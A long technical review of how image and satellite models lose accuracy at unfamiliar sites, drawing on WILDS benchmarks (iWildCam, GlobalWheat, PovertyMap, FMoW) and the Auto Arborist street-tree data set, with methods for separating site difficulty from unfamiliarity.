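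Their evidence for a weak correlation is thin because it comes from two selection rules and three runs. The macro F1 scores are evidence against it, since the checkpoints that did better on the validation cameras also did better on the test cameras, by 3.4 points. The experiment is stronger evidence that the selection rule can matter as much as the method. In one run, the two rules picked checkpoints whose OOD test scores differed by almost 6 points, over three times the original difference between CORAL and ERM. If two papers report scores a point or two apart and don't explain how they chose their checkpoints, we can learn little from comparing the scores.

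The validation cameras matter more when a method searches through many settings. *AutoFT* (2024) describes a method that adapts a pretrained model by trying 500 combinations of training objectives and settings and keeping the one that scores best on 1,000 validation images. When those images came from the OOD validation cameras instead of known cameras, the final model's OOD test score rose from 35.8 to 38.3, while its ID test score fell from 52.3 to 51.0. Using only 200 images from the OOD validation cameras still gave an OOD score of 37.2, and using 10,000 rather than 1,000 did not help. A team with little time to label may therefore benefit from labeling a few hundred images from cameras outside the training set, even if it never trains on them directly.

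### Does a better score at known cameras mean a better score at new ones?

If models that do better on known cameras also do better on new ones, developers could focus on improving the ID score and largely ignore how to choose validation cameras. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this pattern holds on several benchmarks. They trained many different models on each benchmark and plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score.

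The points often lie close to a straight line, especially after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale. The probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The pattern is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD score) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID score) + b

where a and b are the same for all models in the group.

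Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the images of each form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The centres of the clouds lie at μ and −μ, and their spread is σ. A classifier draws a flat boundary between them, perpendicular to a direction θ of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ). At a new site, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α and the spread by a factor γ, and the centres also move by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Accuracy is now

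Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy at known sites gets about 76% at the new one, and a model with 97.7% gets about 92%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to what the models have learned. That is doubtful for camera traps, because a model may have learned to rely on backgrounds, which change at a new camera.

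On iWildCam, the fit was looser than on most of the other benchmarks. For 66 models pretrained on ImageNet, the line accounted for 88% of the variation in OOD scores (R² = 0.881). For 63 models trained from scratch, it accounted for only 54%. On the WILDS satellite images, the figure was 98%. The two groups of iWildCam models also followed different lines, so predicting a model's OOD score requires knowing how it was trained as well as its ID score. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet, which has more varied viewpoints, helps a network recognize animals from angles that the training cameras lack. On an earlier version of the data, with a different ID split, the trend was even less regular.

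Scores at known and new cameras can also correlate across dozens of models, from poor to good, even if many models of similar quality rank in a different order at new cameras. CORAL was worse than ERM at known cameras and slightly better at new ones. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), which studies networks small enough to run on the camera itself, provides a clearer example. Training one of them with extra information about where images were taken raised its ID score from 69.1 to 70.9 but lowered its OOD score from 67.7 to 63.2.

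Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the overall correlation can hide groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They used DomainBed's version of the Caltech data, with one camera held out, but did not test iWildCam. Across nearly 3,000 models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89. They then searched the 6,122 images from the held-out camera for a subset that made this correlation as low as possible. On one subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77.

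A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 84% of the images at a new camera are easy daylight shots and 16% are night shots. Model X recognizes 60% of the animals by day and 50% by night, while model Y recognizes 80% by day and 40% by night. Overall, Y's accuracy is about 74% and X's is about 58%. If Y also has the higher ID score, the usual comparison will show that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, but anyone who relies on it to choose a model for nocturnal animals will pick Y, which is worse at night.

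A search through thousands of images could well find some subset with a negative correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues select the images with one set of models and measure the correlation with another. They also show that random subsets keep the positive correlation and that the most frequently misclassified images have a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. Many of the selected images show bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out more often show centred bobcats in daylight, like those in the training data. The camera-trap result comes from a single held-out camera, so it does not establish that the same reversal occurs on iWildCam's 48 test cameras, but it is a good reason to score their night and daytime images separately.

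### Larger pretrained models

The largest gains on iWildCam have come from models already trained on far more varied images. The strongest entries fine-tune a version of CLIP, meaning that they continue its training on images from the 243 cameras. *AutoFT* reports that a medium-sized CLIP without fine-tuning has a macro F1 of only 8.7 on the ID test and 11.0 on the OOD test. Such low scores are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the OOD images are harder for a model trained on neither group of cameras.

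| Model and training | Macro F1, ID | Macro F1, OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM (2021) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| PNASNet, ERM | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Large vision transformer, ERM | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Large vision transformer, Model Soups | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| Large CLIP, FLYP (2022) | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| Large CLIP, AutoFT (2024) | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

Model Soups combines more than 70 models fine-tuned with different settings. FLYP, from *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), keeps CLIP's original training task by turning each label into a short caption and training the model to match images with captions. AutoFT uses the OOD validation cameras to search for a training objective. Both FLYP and AutoFT then average the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original CLIP.

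By 2024, the best of these models scored higher at cameras it had never seen (52.0) than the original baseline did at familiar ones (47.0). But the score at familiar cameras rose too, so the gap narrowed only from 16.0 points to 11.5. In both 2021 and 2024, the shortfall from a perfect score was about 30% larger at new cameras than at familiar ones.

More labels had a similar effect to a larger network. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with labels from 3,215 extra cameras. It reached 44.0 at new cameras, ahead of the large vision transformer with ordinary training, and its gap of 10.6 points is smaller than any in the table.

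Fine-tuning may cause some of the remaining gap. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, broke down CLIP's image representation into a large set of features, such as "ladder" or "red paint", of which only a few are active for any image. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the original features. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model, as FLYP and AutoFT do, raised this to 43%. Their method penalizes the model for activating features that were inactive for the same image before fine-tuning, so training mostly changes the strength of features that were already active. They developed it mainly on ImageNet and its variants, but the same reasoning applies to camera traps. A model that replaces general features with ones that suit its training cameras has fewer features that are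 useful at a new camera.

Recent results are hard to rank against AutoFT because they often use a different metric. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which tests another way of limiting how far fine-tuning changes CLIP, reports accuracy on iWildCam. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* lists FLYP at 76.2 for both known and new cameras. That figure is evidently accuracy, since FLYP's macro F1 is 59.9 on known cameras and 46.0 on new ones. FLYP's accuracy is therefore the same on both, even though its macro F1 is almost 14 points lower on new cameras.

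## Countries and regions in WILDS: telling a harder place from an unfamiliar one

iWildCam splits its cameras at random between training and testing, so the new cameras should be about as difficult as the familiar ones. Countries are fewer and differ more, so a held-out country may be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads, the spikes that hold the grain. Some regions grow wheat more densely than others, and tightly packed heads are difficult to tell apart. If a detector trained in Europe does badly in a dense American field, it might have done nearly as badly after training on American fields alone.

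Suppose a model scores 70 at the sites in its training pool and 50 at a new site, so the ID-OOD gap is 20 points. Its makers then label some images from the new site, swap them for an equal number of training images and train again. On the remaining images from the new site, the retrained model scores 60. The gap now splits into two parts:

70 − 50 = (70 − 60) + (60 − 50)

Training on the site raised the score from 50 to 60, so the model had lost those 10 points because the site was unfamiliar. The gap between 60 and 70 remains even when the site is familiar, so it reflects how much harder the site is for this kind of model.

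An easier test set can also hide a loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It was right on 75.4% of new reviews in those categories and 75.2% of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, a category it had not seen. The two scores are almost the same, but a model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% in that category.

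### Five ways to measure the familiar score

Koh and colleagues describe five in-distribution comparisons. In the table, "test sites" are the sites the official split holds out, although two of the comparisons deliberately train on some data from those sites.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test sites only | Test sites |
| Mixed-to-test | Training sites and test sites | Test sites |
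| Train-to-train | Training sites | New data from the training sites |
| Average | All groups | All groups together, compared with the worst group |
| Random split | A random part of all the data | Another random part |

The test-to-test comparison is the cleanest because the familiar and unfamiliar models are tested on the same images, so any difference in difficulty cancels out. But the familiar model will be at a disadvantage unless there are as many labelled examples from the test sites as the official training set contains, and none of the ten WILDS data sets has that many.

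WILDS left out a set of New York police records that was large enough to train a model on the Bronx alone. Of the stopped pedestrians whom one model flagged as carrying a weapon, 22.4% in Manhattan had one, compared with 7.5% in the Bronx. A model trained on the same number of stops, all from the Bronx, did no better there, at 7.4%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for some places and groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

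The worked example uses the mixed-to-test comparison. It also keeps the test images fixed, but needs far fewer labels from the test sites. However, the model has to fit both groups of sites at once. A model trained only on the test sites might do better there, so mixed-to-test can understate how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. It also helps check whether the task is feasible. If no model can fit both groups even with data from both, a better method of generalizing is unlikely to help.

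WILDS uses the train-to-train comparison for the camera traps. It requires only one trained model, evaluated on both test sets, and no extra labeled data from the test sites. But it does not control for difficulty, so it is reliable only when there are many sites and the held-out ones are chosen at random.

The average comparison suits subpopulation shift, where the OOD score is the worst group's score. It needs no extra training, but the worst group may be harder than the others, or may score low by chance. In the official WILDS data set of Amazon reviews, the model's average accuracy is 71.9%, while its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is 53.8%. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would bring the 10th-percentile figure down to 65.4%. More than a third of the 18-point gap could therefore be due to chance. A ranking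 of cities with only 75 labelled trees each would have the same problem.

A random split is simple, but its test set has a different mix of easy and hard sites from the official test set. With images of places, it also risks leakage. WILDS uses a random split only for its molecule dataset.

### Wheat fields on other continents

GlobalWheat contains 6,515 overhead images of wheat fields in 12 countries, and the model has to draw a box around every wheat head. The images come from 47 sessions, each at one location and time with one sensor. Accuracy for an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, false boxes and missed heads. Koh and colleagues average this over the images in each session, then over the sessions.

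| Set | Places | Sessions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | France, Norway, Switzerland, UK, Belgium | 18 | 2,943 |
| ID test | The same sessions | 18 | 357 |
| OOD validation | Japan, China, Sudan | 8 | 1,424 |
| OOD test | Australia, USA, Mexico, Canada | 21 | 1,434 |

In the train-to-train comparison, the detector scored 77.1% in Europe and 51.2% on the OOD test, a gap of almost 26 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues randomly divided each test session in half and moved one half into training, where it replaced about a quarter of the European images. On the other half, a detector trained on this mix scored 63.3%, while the original scored 49.6%. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the score by 13.7 points, about half the train-to-train gap.

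The balance between difficulty and unfamiliarity varied greatly within North America:

| Test session | With the session in training | Trained on Europe only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Kansas, mean of four sessions | 72.2% | 50.9% | 21.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, first session | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, second session | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |

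The Kansas fields were fairly easy once the detector had trained on them. The Maricopa images were difficult even with that training, because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some heads, but they were also unfamiliar. In Saskatoon, a detector trained only on European images did almost as well as one trained on local images. All three places were on a continent missing from the European training data, so knowing that a continent was held out does little to predict the size of the loss. Growth stage doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the four Kansas sessions were at different stages and had similar scores.

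The average over sessions is also somewhat sensitive to small sessions. One Australian session has eight images in the reduced test set but counts as much as Saskatoon, which has 100. Most of its images contain no wheat heads, and an image without wheat heads scores either 0% or 100%.

The 13.7 points measure unfamiliarity with particular sessions rather than with a continent, because the mixed training set contains images taken with the same sensor at the same location as the test images. A farmer in Kansas who obtained labelled images from Saskatoon might gain much less. Measuring that gain would require adding other North American sessions to the training set and keeping the tested session out.

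### Village wealth in unseen African countries

In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of household wealth, so researchers want to estimate wealth from satellite images in places without recent surveys. PovertyMap has images of 19,669 villages and urban locations in 23 African countries. Each image has seven bands from a Landsat satellite and one that records lights at night. The model predicts an index of the assets that households own.

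The score is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and actual wealth, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. r doesn't change if every prediction is too high by the same amount, so a model can score well and still get the overall level of wealth wrong. A model can also get a fairly high r by telling towns from countryside, because towns are usually richer. Koh and colleagues therefore calculate r separately for urban and rural areas and use the lower figure, which is usually the rural one.

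WILDS repeats the experiment with five different sets of held-out countries and averages the results. Each time, the model trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. Another four or five countries are used for OOD validation, and another four or five for the OOD test. In the mixed-to-test comparison, the training set is the same size but draws on all the countries, so it contains fewer images from each.

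| Training set | Tested in | Overall r | Rural r | Urban r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Training countries | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Official | Held-out countries | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Mixed | Training countries | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mixed | Held-out countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The official score, which is the lower of the urban and rural figures, is 0.60 when the training set covers all countries and 0.45 when the test countries are held out. With all countries in the training set, the model does as well on the test countries as on the others, so the test countries are unfamiliar but no harder. This split assigns countries at random, whereas the wheat split separates whole continents. The train-to-train gap of 0.12 is close to the mixed-to-test gap of 0.15.

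Part of the loss may come from differences between countries in the signs of wealth. Koh and colleagues cite work that used metal roofs to identify richer households in Kenya and Uganda, where poorer ones had thatch. Elsewhere, a metal roof might be a sign of poverty, and adding more labelled villages from Kenya would not correct a model that treated it as a sign of wealth.

Labelled neighbours probably account for another part of the drop. Villages close together tend to be similarly wealthy, and Koh and colleagues divided the images from the training countries at random, so training and ID test images can overlap on the ground. They report a much larger drop than the creators of the original data, who kept such images apart and measured ID and OOD performance in separate experiments. Koh and colleagues consider the overlap reasonable because a model can rely more on memorized neighbours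 as surveys cover more of a country. That reasoning applies to filling gaps in a partial survey, but not to a country with surveyed villages in only one corner.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on correcting estimates in new places, reports more recent results for one of the five divisions of countries, with the validation and test countries pooled into one group of ten. A network of the same type as in 2021 had an overall r of 0.868 on new images from the training countries and 0.830 on images from the other ten. The gap of about 0.04 matches the overall gap in the original results, which was much smaller than the rural gap.

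On the same division of countries, *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports an r of 0.860 overall and 0.580 in the worse of urban and rural areas. The method adapts the model to a few images from the target before making predictions, so it has more information than ordinary training provides. Its 0.580 also isn't directly comparable to the 0.45 from 2021, which is an average over five divisions that vary in difficulty.

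### FMoW holds out years, not regions

Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of satellite images from over 200 countries. The task is to identify which of 62 types of building or land use an image shows. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the out-of-distribution test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. The two sets share no exact locations, but both include images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The official score is the model's accuracy in whichever of these five regions it is least accurate.

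The test therefore combines domain generalization over time with subpopulation shift over regions. Descriptions of it are often imprecise about this. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* describes a test set from 17 held-out countries, but the official split does not hold out countries. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) describes the test sets of both FMoW and PovertyMap as subpopulation shifts, which fits FMoW's regions but not its later years or PovertyMap's unseen countries.

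| Test images | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 69.1% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.9% |
| 2016–2018 | 32.3% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% |

Worst-region accuracy fell 26 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, but the worst region differed between the two periods. Africa was one of the two best regions in the earlier years, and accuracy there fell by almost 37 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with ones from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose to 48.6%. By this comparison, unfamiliarity lowered worst-region accuracy by 16.3 points.

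Accuracy fell much less in Oceania than in Africa, although both have few training images. Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift may contribute, because African images show many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. But the model did well on African images from the earlier years, so something must also have changed over time, such as the mix of buildings in the images or how the images look. Accuracy declined gradually, rather than dropping when images arrived from a new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014.

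*Proposal2Adapter* reaches 46.5% in the worst region, close to the 48.6% that the 2021 model achieved with later images in its training set. But *Proposal2Adapter* uses CLIP, which might score well above 48.6% if it were also trained on later images, so the gap may still be large. Measuring the gap requires a separate mixed-to-test comparison for each new model.

#### Dividing the drop without retraining

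Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in another way. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution. They train a second classifier to tell examples from P and Q apart, then use its answers to give more weight to examples that are common in both. These weighted examples form a shared distribution S. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average losses on examples like x under P and Q, the total increase in loss is the sum of three parts:

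- Familiar but harder examples: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]. This is large if the examples that P shares with Q were already difficult in training.
- Changed labels: E_S[R_Q − R_P]. This is large if similar examples have different labels in the new place, like metal roofs that indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another.
- New examples: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]. This is large if the model does badly on examples that were rare or absent in training.

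In an example constructed from census data, a model trained to predict who has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. A change in how the model's inputs relate to employment accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, people unlike those in the training data for 1.4, and a larger share of people whose employment is hard to predict for 0.8. The model's inputs left out education, which affects employment and differed between the two samples. Including it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

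For ordinary training on FMoW, changes in which images occur mattered more than changes in their labels. DANN, one of the methods tried on iWildCam, reduced the loss from the changed images but increased the loss from the changed labels, so it did no better overall. This analysis complements mixed-to-test but can't replace it, because a new kind of image might be difficult even for a model that has trained on it.

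#### Using FMoW to compare countries

In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) turned FMoW into a test of location by ignoring the years and keeping 152,196 images from 25 countries with plenty of data. For each pair of countries, they trained one model on images from the source country and another on images from the target country, then tested both in the target. In this test-to-test comparison, if the target-country model scores 60% and the source-country model 45%, the relative loss is 25%.

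They then examined which measures of distance between countries predict this loss. Their method pairs the data points of one country with those of the other so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. The distance between two points can be the number of kilometres between their locations or the difference between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes.

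| Distance between countries based on | Rank correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.24 |
| Image embeddings from ResNet-50 | 0.46 |
| Location embeddings from GeoCLIP | 0.65 |

The table gives the size of each correlation but not its sign. GeoCLIP takes only a location's coordinates as input, but it learned from geotagged photographs, so it places similar-looking parts of the world close together. GeoCLIP distance correlates with loss more strongly than distance in kilometres does, which suggests that a remote country can still resemble a model's training data. But GeoCLIP distance accounts for only 41% of the variation in loss. Each source model also trained on a single country, whereas a pool of many countries is more likely to include one that resembles the target.

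### Driving images from New York and California

BDD100K is a collection of driving images from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. Koh and colleagues considered it for WILDS, using the task of predicting whether each of nine categories, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appears in an image. They trained on 53,277 images from New York and tested on 9,834 other New York images and 9,477 from California. Average accuracy was 87.9% in New York and 86.9% in California.

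A one-point drop is encouraging for this task, but it doesn't show that driving models in general transfer well between places. Detecting that an image contains a car is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger performance drops for detection and segmentation under similar shifts in the same data, and suspect these tasks are more sensitive. As on iWildCam, average accuracy can also hide errors on rare classes.

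The comparison is also train-to-train, so it could have hidden a loss if the Californian images were easier. Difficulty clearly varies in these data. In another experiment, a model trained on images from all times of day scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. The non-daytime images were evidently easier for this task, perhaps because they show fewer of the nine categories or because lights make cars conspicuous. A mixed-to-test comparison, with some Californian images in the training set, would have shown whether the true loss was more than one point.

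### A benchmark made of shifts that hurt

WILDS left out BDD100K because its performance drop was too small. Suppose a team tries 20 splits by location, and the model loses 15 points on ten of them and one point on the other ten. The average loss is 8 points, but if the team publishes only the ten harmful splits, readers will see an average of 15. They may then expect too large a loss in the next city and pay for local labels they don't need.

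The design of a split and the choice of score can also widen the gap. On FMoW, average accuracy falls by 6.7 points between the earlier and later years, while worst-region accuracy falls by 26. On PovertyMap, the overall correlation falls by 0.04 and the official score by 0.12. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues rearranged the sets of an earlier competition so that training and test images came from different continents. These choices are reasonable, because an aid agency needs to distinguish poor villages from slightly less poor ones, and a high average doesn't help the region where the model fails. But the published gaps come from tests that are more demanding than a typical move from one place to another.

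This selection makes sense for comparing training methods, because a method can't recover accuracy that ordinary training doesn't lose. However, it only partly tests the harm such methods can do. On iWildCam, CORAL gained a little accuracy at new cameras but lost more at known ones. On data like BDD100K, where accuracy drops only about a point in the new place, a method with a similar effect could lower accuracy in New York and gain almost nothing in California. A benchmark would need to include some harmless shifts to measure this.

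## Auto Arborist: street trees in 23 cities

Auto Arborist is a data set of street trees in which each site is a city. Beery and colleagues trained one model on each of 23 cities, one on each of three regions and one on nearly the whole collection, then tested every model in every city. Researchers can therefore compare which training sites help at a given test site, which they can't do with most WILDS data sets because those have a single training pool.

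The models identify a tree's genus from photographs. Cities normally get this information from a tree census, which is expensive. Los Angeles spent $2 million and 18 months on a recent one, and even cities that can afford a census often wait five to ten years before the next. A model that worked without a local census would help most in cities that are short of money.

### From census records to labelled photographs

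The labels come from tree censuses, which many cities publish online with each tree's coordinates and genus or species. Beery and colleagues collected about five million usable records from the censuses of 23 cities in the United States and Canada. They corrected misspelled names and swapped coordinates, then matched each record with an aerial image and with Google Street View images taken since 2018 from 2 to 10 metres away. They dropped street images that showed too little of a tree, since the tree might have died, and images with people in them. This left 2,637,208 trees of 344 genera. They labelled trees by genus rather than species because hybrids and subspecies make species names messy, and because ecologists and city planners told them that a map of genera would already be useful.

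The data are uneven across cities and genera. New York has 560,069 trees and Charlottesville has 1,571. Los Angeles has 202 genera and Kitchener, Ontario, has 26. Across all cities, 29 genera are "frequent", with at least 20,000 examples each; 150 are "common", with at least 100; and 165, almost half, are "rare", with fewer than 100.

*Mapping Urban Trees Across North America with the Auto Arborist Dataset* (Beery and Huang, 2022) announced the release of all the tree records and of images for a million trees. Google withdrew the data set on May 27, 2025, because of the cost of maintaining it, so only teams that already have a copy can score new models on it.

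### Three levels of split

Beery and colleagues cut each city into a training zone and a test zone, usually along a line of latitude or longitude. They never train on a test zone. The training zones form pools of three sizes:

- A city pool is the training zone of one city.
- A regional pool combines the training zones of the cities in the West, Central or East region, except for one holdout city. The regions have eight, five and ten cities.
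- The full pool combines the three regional pools, so it covers 20 cities and still leaves out the same three.

The holdout cities are Santa Monica in the West, Boulder in the Central region and Pittsburgh in the East. For the regional and full models, the holdout cities' test zones are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, and the test zones of the other cities in the pool are in-distribution (ID) tests.

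Splitting a city by area makes a harder ID test than splitting by alternating days, as in the Caltech camera traps. If a city planted all its ginkgos in the south and the south is the test zone, a model trained on that city alone has no ginkgos in its training data. Street tree species are often clustered in this way. *WHU-STree* (2025), a data set of laser scans and photographs from two Chinese cities, reports that a street in Nanjing typically has only one or a few species and that rare species grow in only a few places. In Auto Arborist, too, the mix of genera differs somewhat between a city's two zones, so the ID test also involves some label shift.

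### City, region or continent

For the main comparison, Beery and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on single street-level images. Averaged over the 23 cities, training on a regional pool gave class-averaged recall 18.3 points higher than training on the city's own training zone, and training on the full pool gave recall 21.3 points higher. Networks trained on the full pool averaged 46.1%, which implies about 25% for those trained on one city.

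| Training pool | Street-level image | Aerial image |
|---|---|---|
| City | About 25% | Not reported |
| Region, averaged over all cities | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Full | 46.1% | 18.7% |

Most of the gain came from trees in a city's own region. The full pool has more than twice as many trees as the largest regional pool, but it added only about 3 points. In some cities the regional model did as well or slightly better. With aerial images, the full pool added nothing. Beery and colleagues suspect that the quality of aerial images varies between regions, which could make trees from other regions less useful.

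Expanding the training data from one city to its region gives the model more trees, more kinds of street, and genera that the city's own training zone lacks. The added genera may matter a lot, because every genus missing from the training zone scores zero and lowers class-averaged recall. Training on equal numbers of trees from one city, one region and the whole continent would separate the effect of variety from that of size, but Beery and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

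In 20 of the 23 cities, the larger training pools combine the city's own trees with trees from other cities, but in the three holdout cities they contain only trees from other cities. For example, the regional model for Santa Monica trains on no labelled trees from Santa Monica, while the city model trains only on Santa Monica's trees. The larger pools still raised scores in the holdout cities, so a city with a modest census could do better with a model trained elsewhere than with one trained only on its own trees. It might do better still with a model trained on both. Testing this would require adding the holdout city's training zone to the pool. The same mixed-to-test comparison is needed to measure how much the model loses because the city is unfamiliar.

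### Scores in the holdout cities

The best model combines up to three street-level images with the aerial image. It averages the scores that the street-level images give to each genus, then mixes in the aerial score:

combined score = s · street score + (1 − s) · aerial score

The model learns a separate weight s, between 0 and 1, for each genus in each region. It gives aerial images some weight only for genera with at least about 400 training examples. The mean rows below are unweighted averages of the published city scores.

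| City | Accuracy | Class-averaged recall | Recall, frequent genera | Recall, common genera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica | 56.3% | 43.3% | 64.9% | 44.1% |
| Boulder | 73.2% | 42.2% | 58.6% | 32.9% |
| Pittsburgh | 78.8% | 54.9% | 71.8% | 44.0% |
| Mean of the 3 holdout cities | 69.4% | 46.8% | 65.1% | 40.3% |
| Mean of the 20 training cities | 77.7% | 49.9% | 65.2% | 41.7% |

Accuracy is 8.3 points lower in the held-out cities than in the training cities. The gap is 3.1 points in class-averaged recall and close to zero for frequent genera. These are train-to-train comparisons, meaning that the same model is scored on two different sets of cities, and they are reliable only with many randomly chosen holdout sites. Among the 20 training cities, class-averaged recall ranges from 18% in Kitchener to 77% in Sioux Falls. Three cities drawn at random from those 20 would typically average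 8 or 9 points above or below the mean of all 20, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. Pittsburgh, a held-out city, beat the training average on every measure.

Two of the three holdout cities are also close to labelled cities in the pool. Santa Monica borders Los Angeles, which has 391,788 trees in the data, and Boulder is about 40 kilometres from Denver. A model could do much worse on a city a thousand kilometres from the nearest labelled one. However, results were best for Pittsburgh, which has no close neighbour in the pool.

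Two pairs of neighbouring cities rank in opposite orders on accuracy and class-averaged recall. Accuracy in Los Angeles is 76.2%, 20 points higher than in Santa Monica, but class-averaged recall is 32.6%, almost 11 points lower. Denver's accuracy (76.5%) is also higher than Boulder's, and its class-averaged recall (29.7%) is much lower. The larger city in each pair has more genera: Los Angeles has 202 (Santa Monica has 126), and Denver has 97 (Boulder has 65). Many of the additional genera have few training examples, and each genus the model fails to recognize lowers the average. In Santa Monica, accuracy is lower than the average recall for frequent genera, so many of its trees must belong to genera that the model recognizes less well.

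### Which cities help each other

Beery and colleagues also arranged the scores in a matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test city. High scores form blocks along the diagonal because models do best in cities in the same part of the continent as their training data. For example, models trained in Seattle, Vancouver or Surrey tend to do well in the other two. Beery and Huang point out that a model for Seattle is better trained on trees from Vancouver than on trees from Pittsburgh.

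A low score in this matrix can mean only that the test city has genera that the training city lacks. Beery and colleagues therefore also computed recall over just the frequent genera found in both the training city's training zone and the test city's test zone. Models trained on large cities such as New York still tended to transfer well, while those trained on small cities tended to transfer badly. San Francisco was an exception, as its model did poorly despite the city's size. No single city was the best training set for all the others, and only the pooled data from all the cities came close to the best result everywhere.

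### How far apart two cities are

The measure of label shift described earlier, which adds up the differences in genus shares between two cities, is called the L1 distance. If p_g is the share of genus g among the training city's trees and q_g its share among the test city's, the distance is

d = Σ_g |p_g − q_g|

Suppose maples, oaks and palms have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one city and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in another. The distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. It would be 0 for identical mixes and 2 for cities with no genus in common. Half the distance is the share of its trees that one city would have to replace to match the other's mix. Here, the first city would have to replace 40% of its trees, all maples, with palms.

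The distance barely reflects differences in rare genera. Suppose a test city has 20 genera, ten of which are absent from the training city and make up 0.1% of the test city's trees each, and that the mix is otherwise the same. The distance is only 0.02, but a model that recognizes the other ten genera perfectly has a class-averaged recall of 50%. The distance also treats all genera as equally different, although a model may confuse two similar genera far more easily than either with a palm.

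Across all pairs of cities, accuracy falls as the distance between them grows. This is partly due to how accuracy is calculated, since it weights each genus by its share of the test trees. Beery and colleagues also found that a small training city with a similar mix of genera can give the same accuracy as a much larger one with a different mix.

For the three training cities that Beery and colleagues plotted in detail, recall on shared, frequent genera was often lower in cities whose mix of genera differed more from the training city's (a model trained in Buffalo did badly almost everywhere). This might suggest that label shift hurts models even on genera that are common in their training data, but the correlation doesn't establish that.

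For a given model, recall on a single genus depends on how the trees of that genus look in the photographs, not on how many there are. If a model recognizes 80% of the maples in one city and 50% in another, and there are enough maples to rule out chance, the maples or their surroundings must look different. Pure label shift can't cause that drop, but it can still change the average recall across genera, because the set of shared genera varies between test cities.

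Appearance probably changes along with the mix of genera. Cities with very different trees tend to have different climates, and so different light, leaf seasons and gardens. The species within a genus also differ between cities. If one city mostly plants Norway maples and another small Japanese maples, both count as maples, so the difference doesn't affect the distance between the cities. A large distance may therefore be as much a sign of a shift in appearance as a cause of errors.

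The mix of genera in the training data can itself reduce recall in the test city. A model trained on 50,000 maples and 200 palms will have learned little about palms and will tend to label ambiguous trees as maples. To test for this effect, a team could retrain the model on trees from the training city, chosen so that each genus has the same share as in the test city, while keeping the total number of trees fixed. If recall in the test city recovered, the mix would have been the cause, and if it didn't, differences in appearance would be the more likely cause.

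### Rare genera

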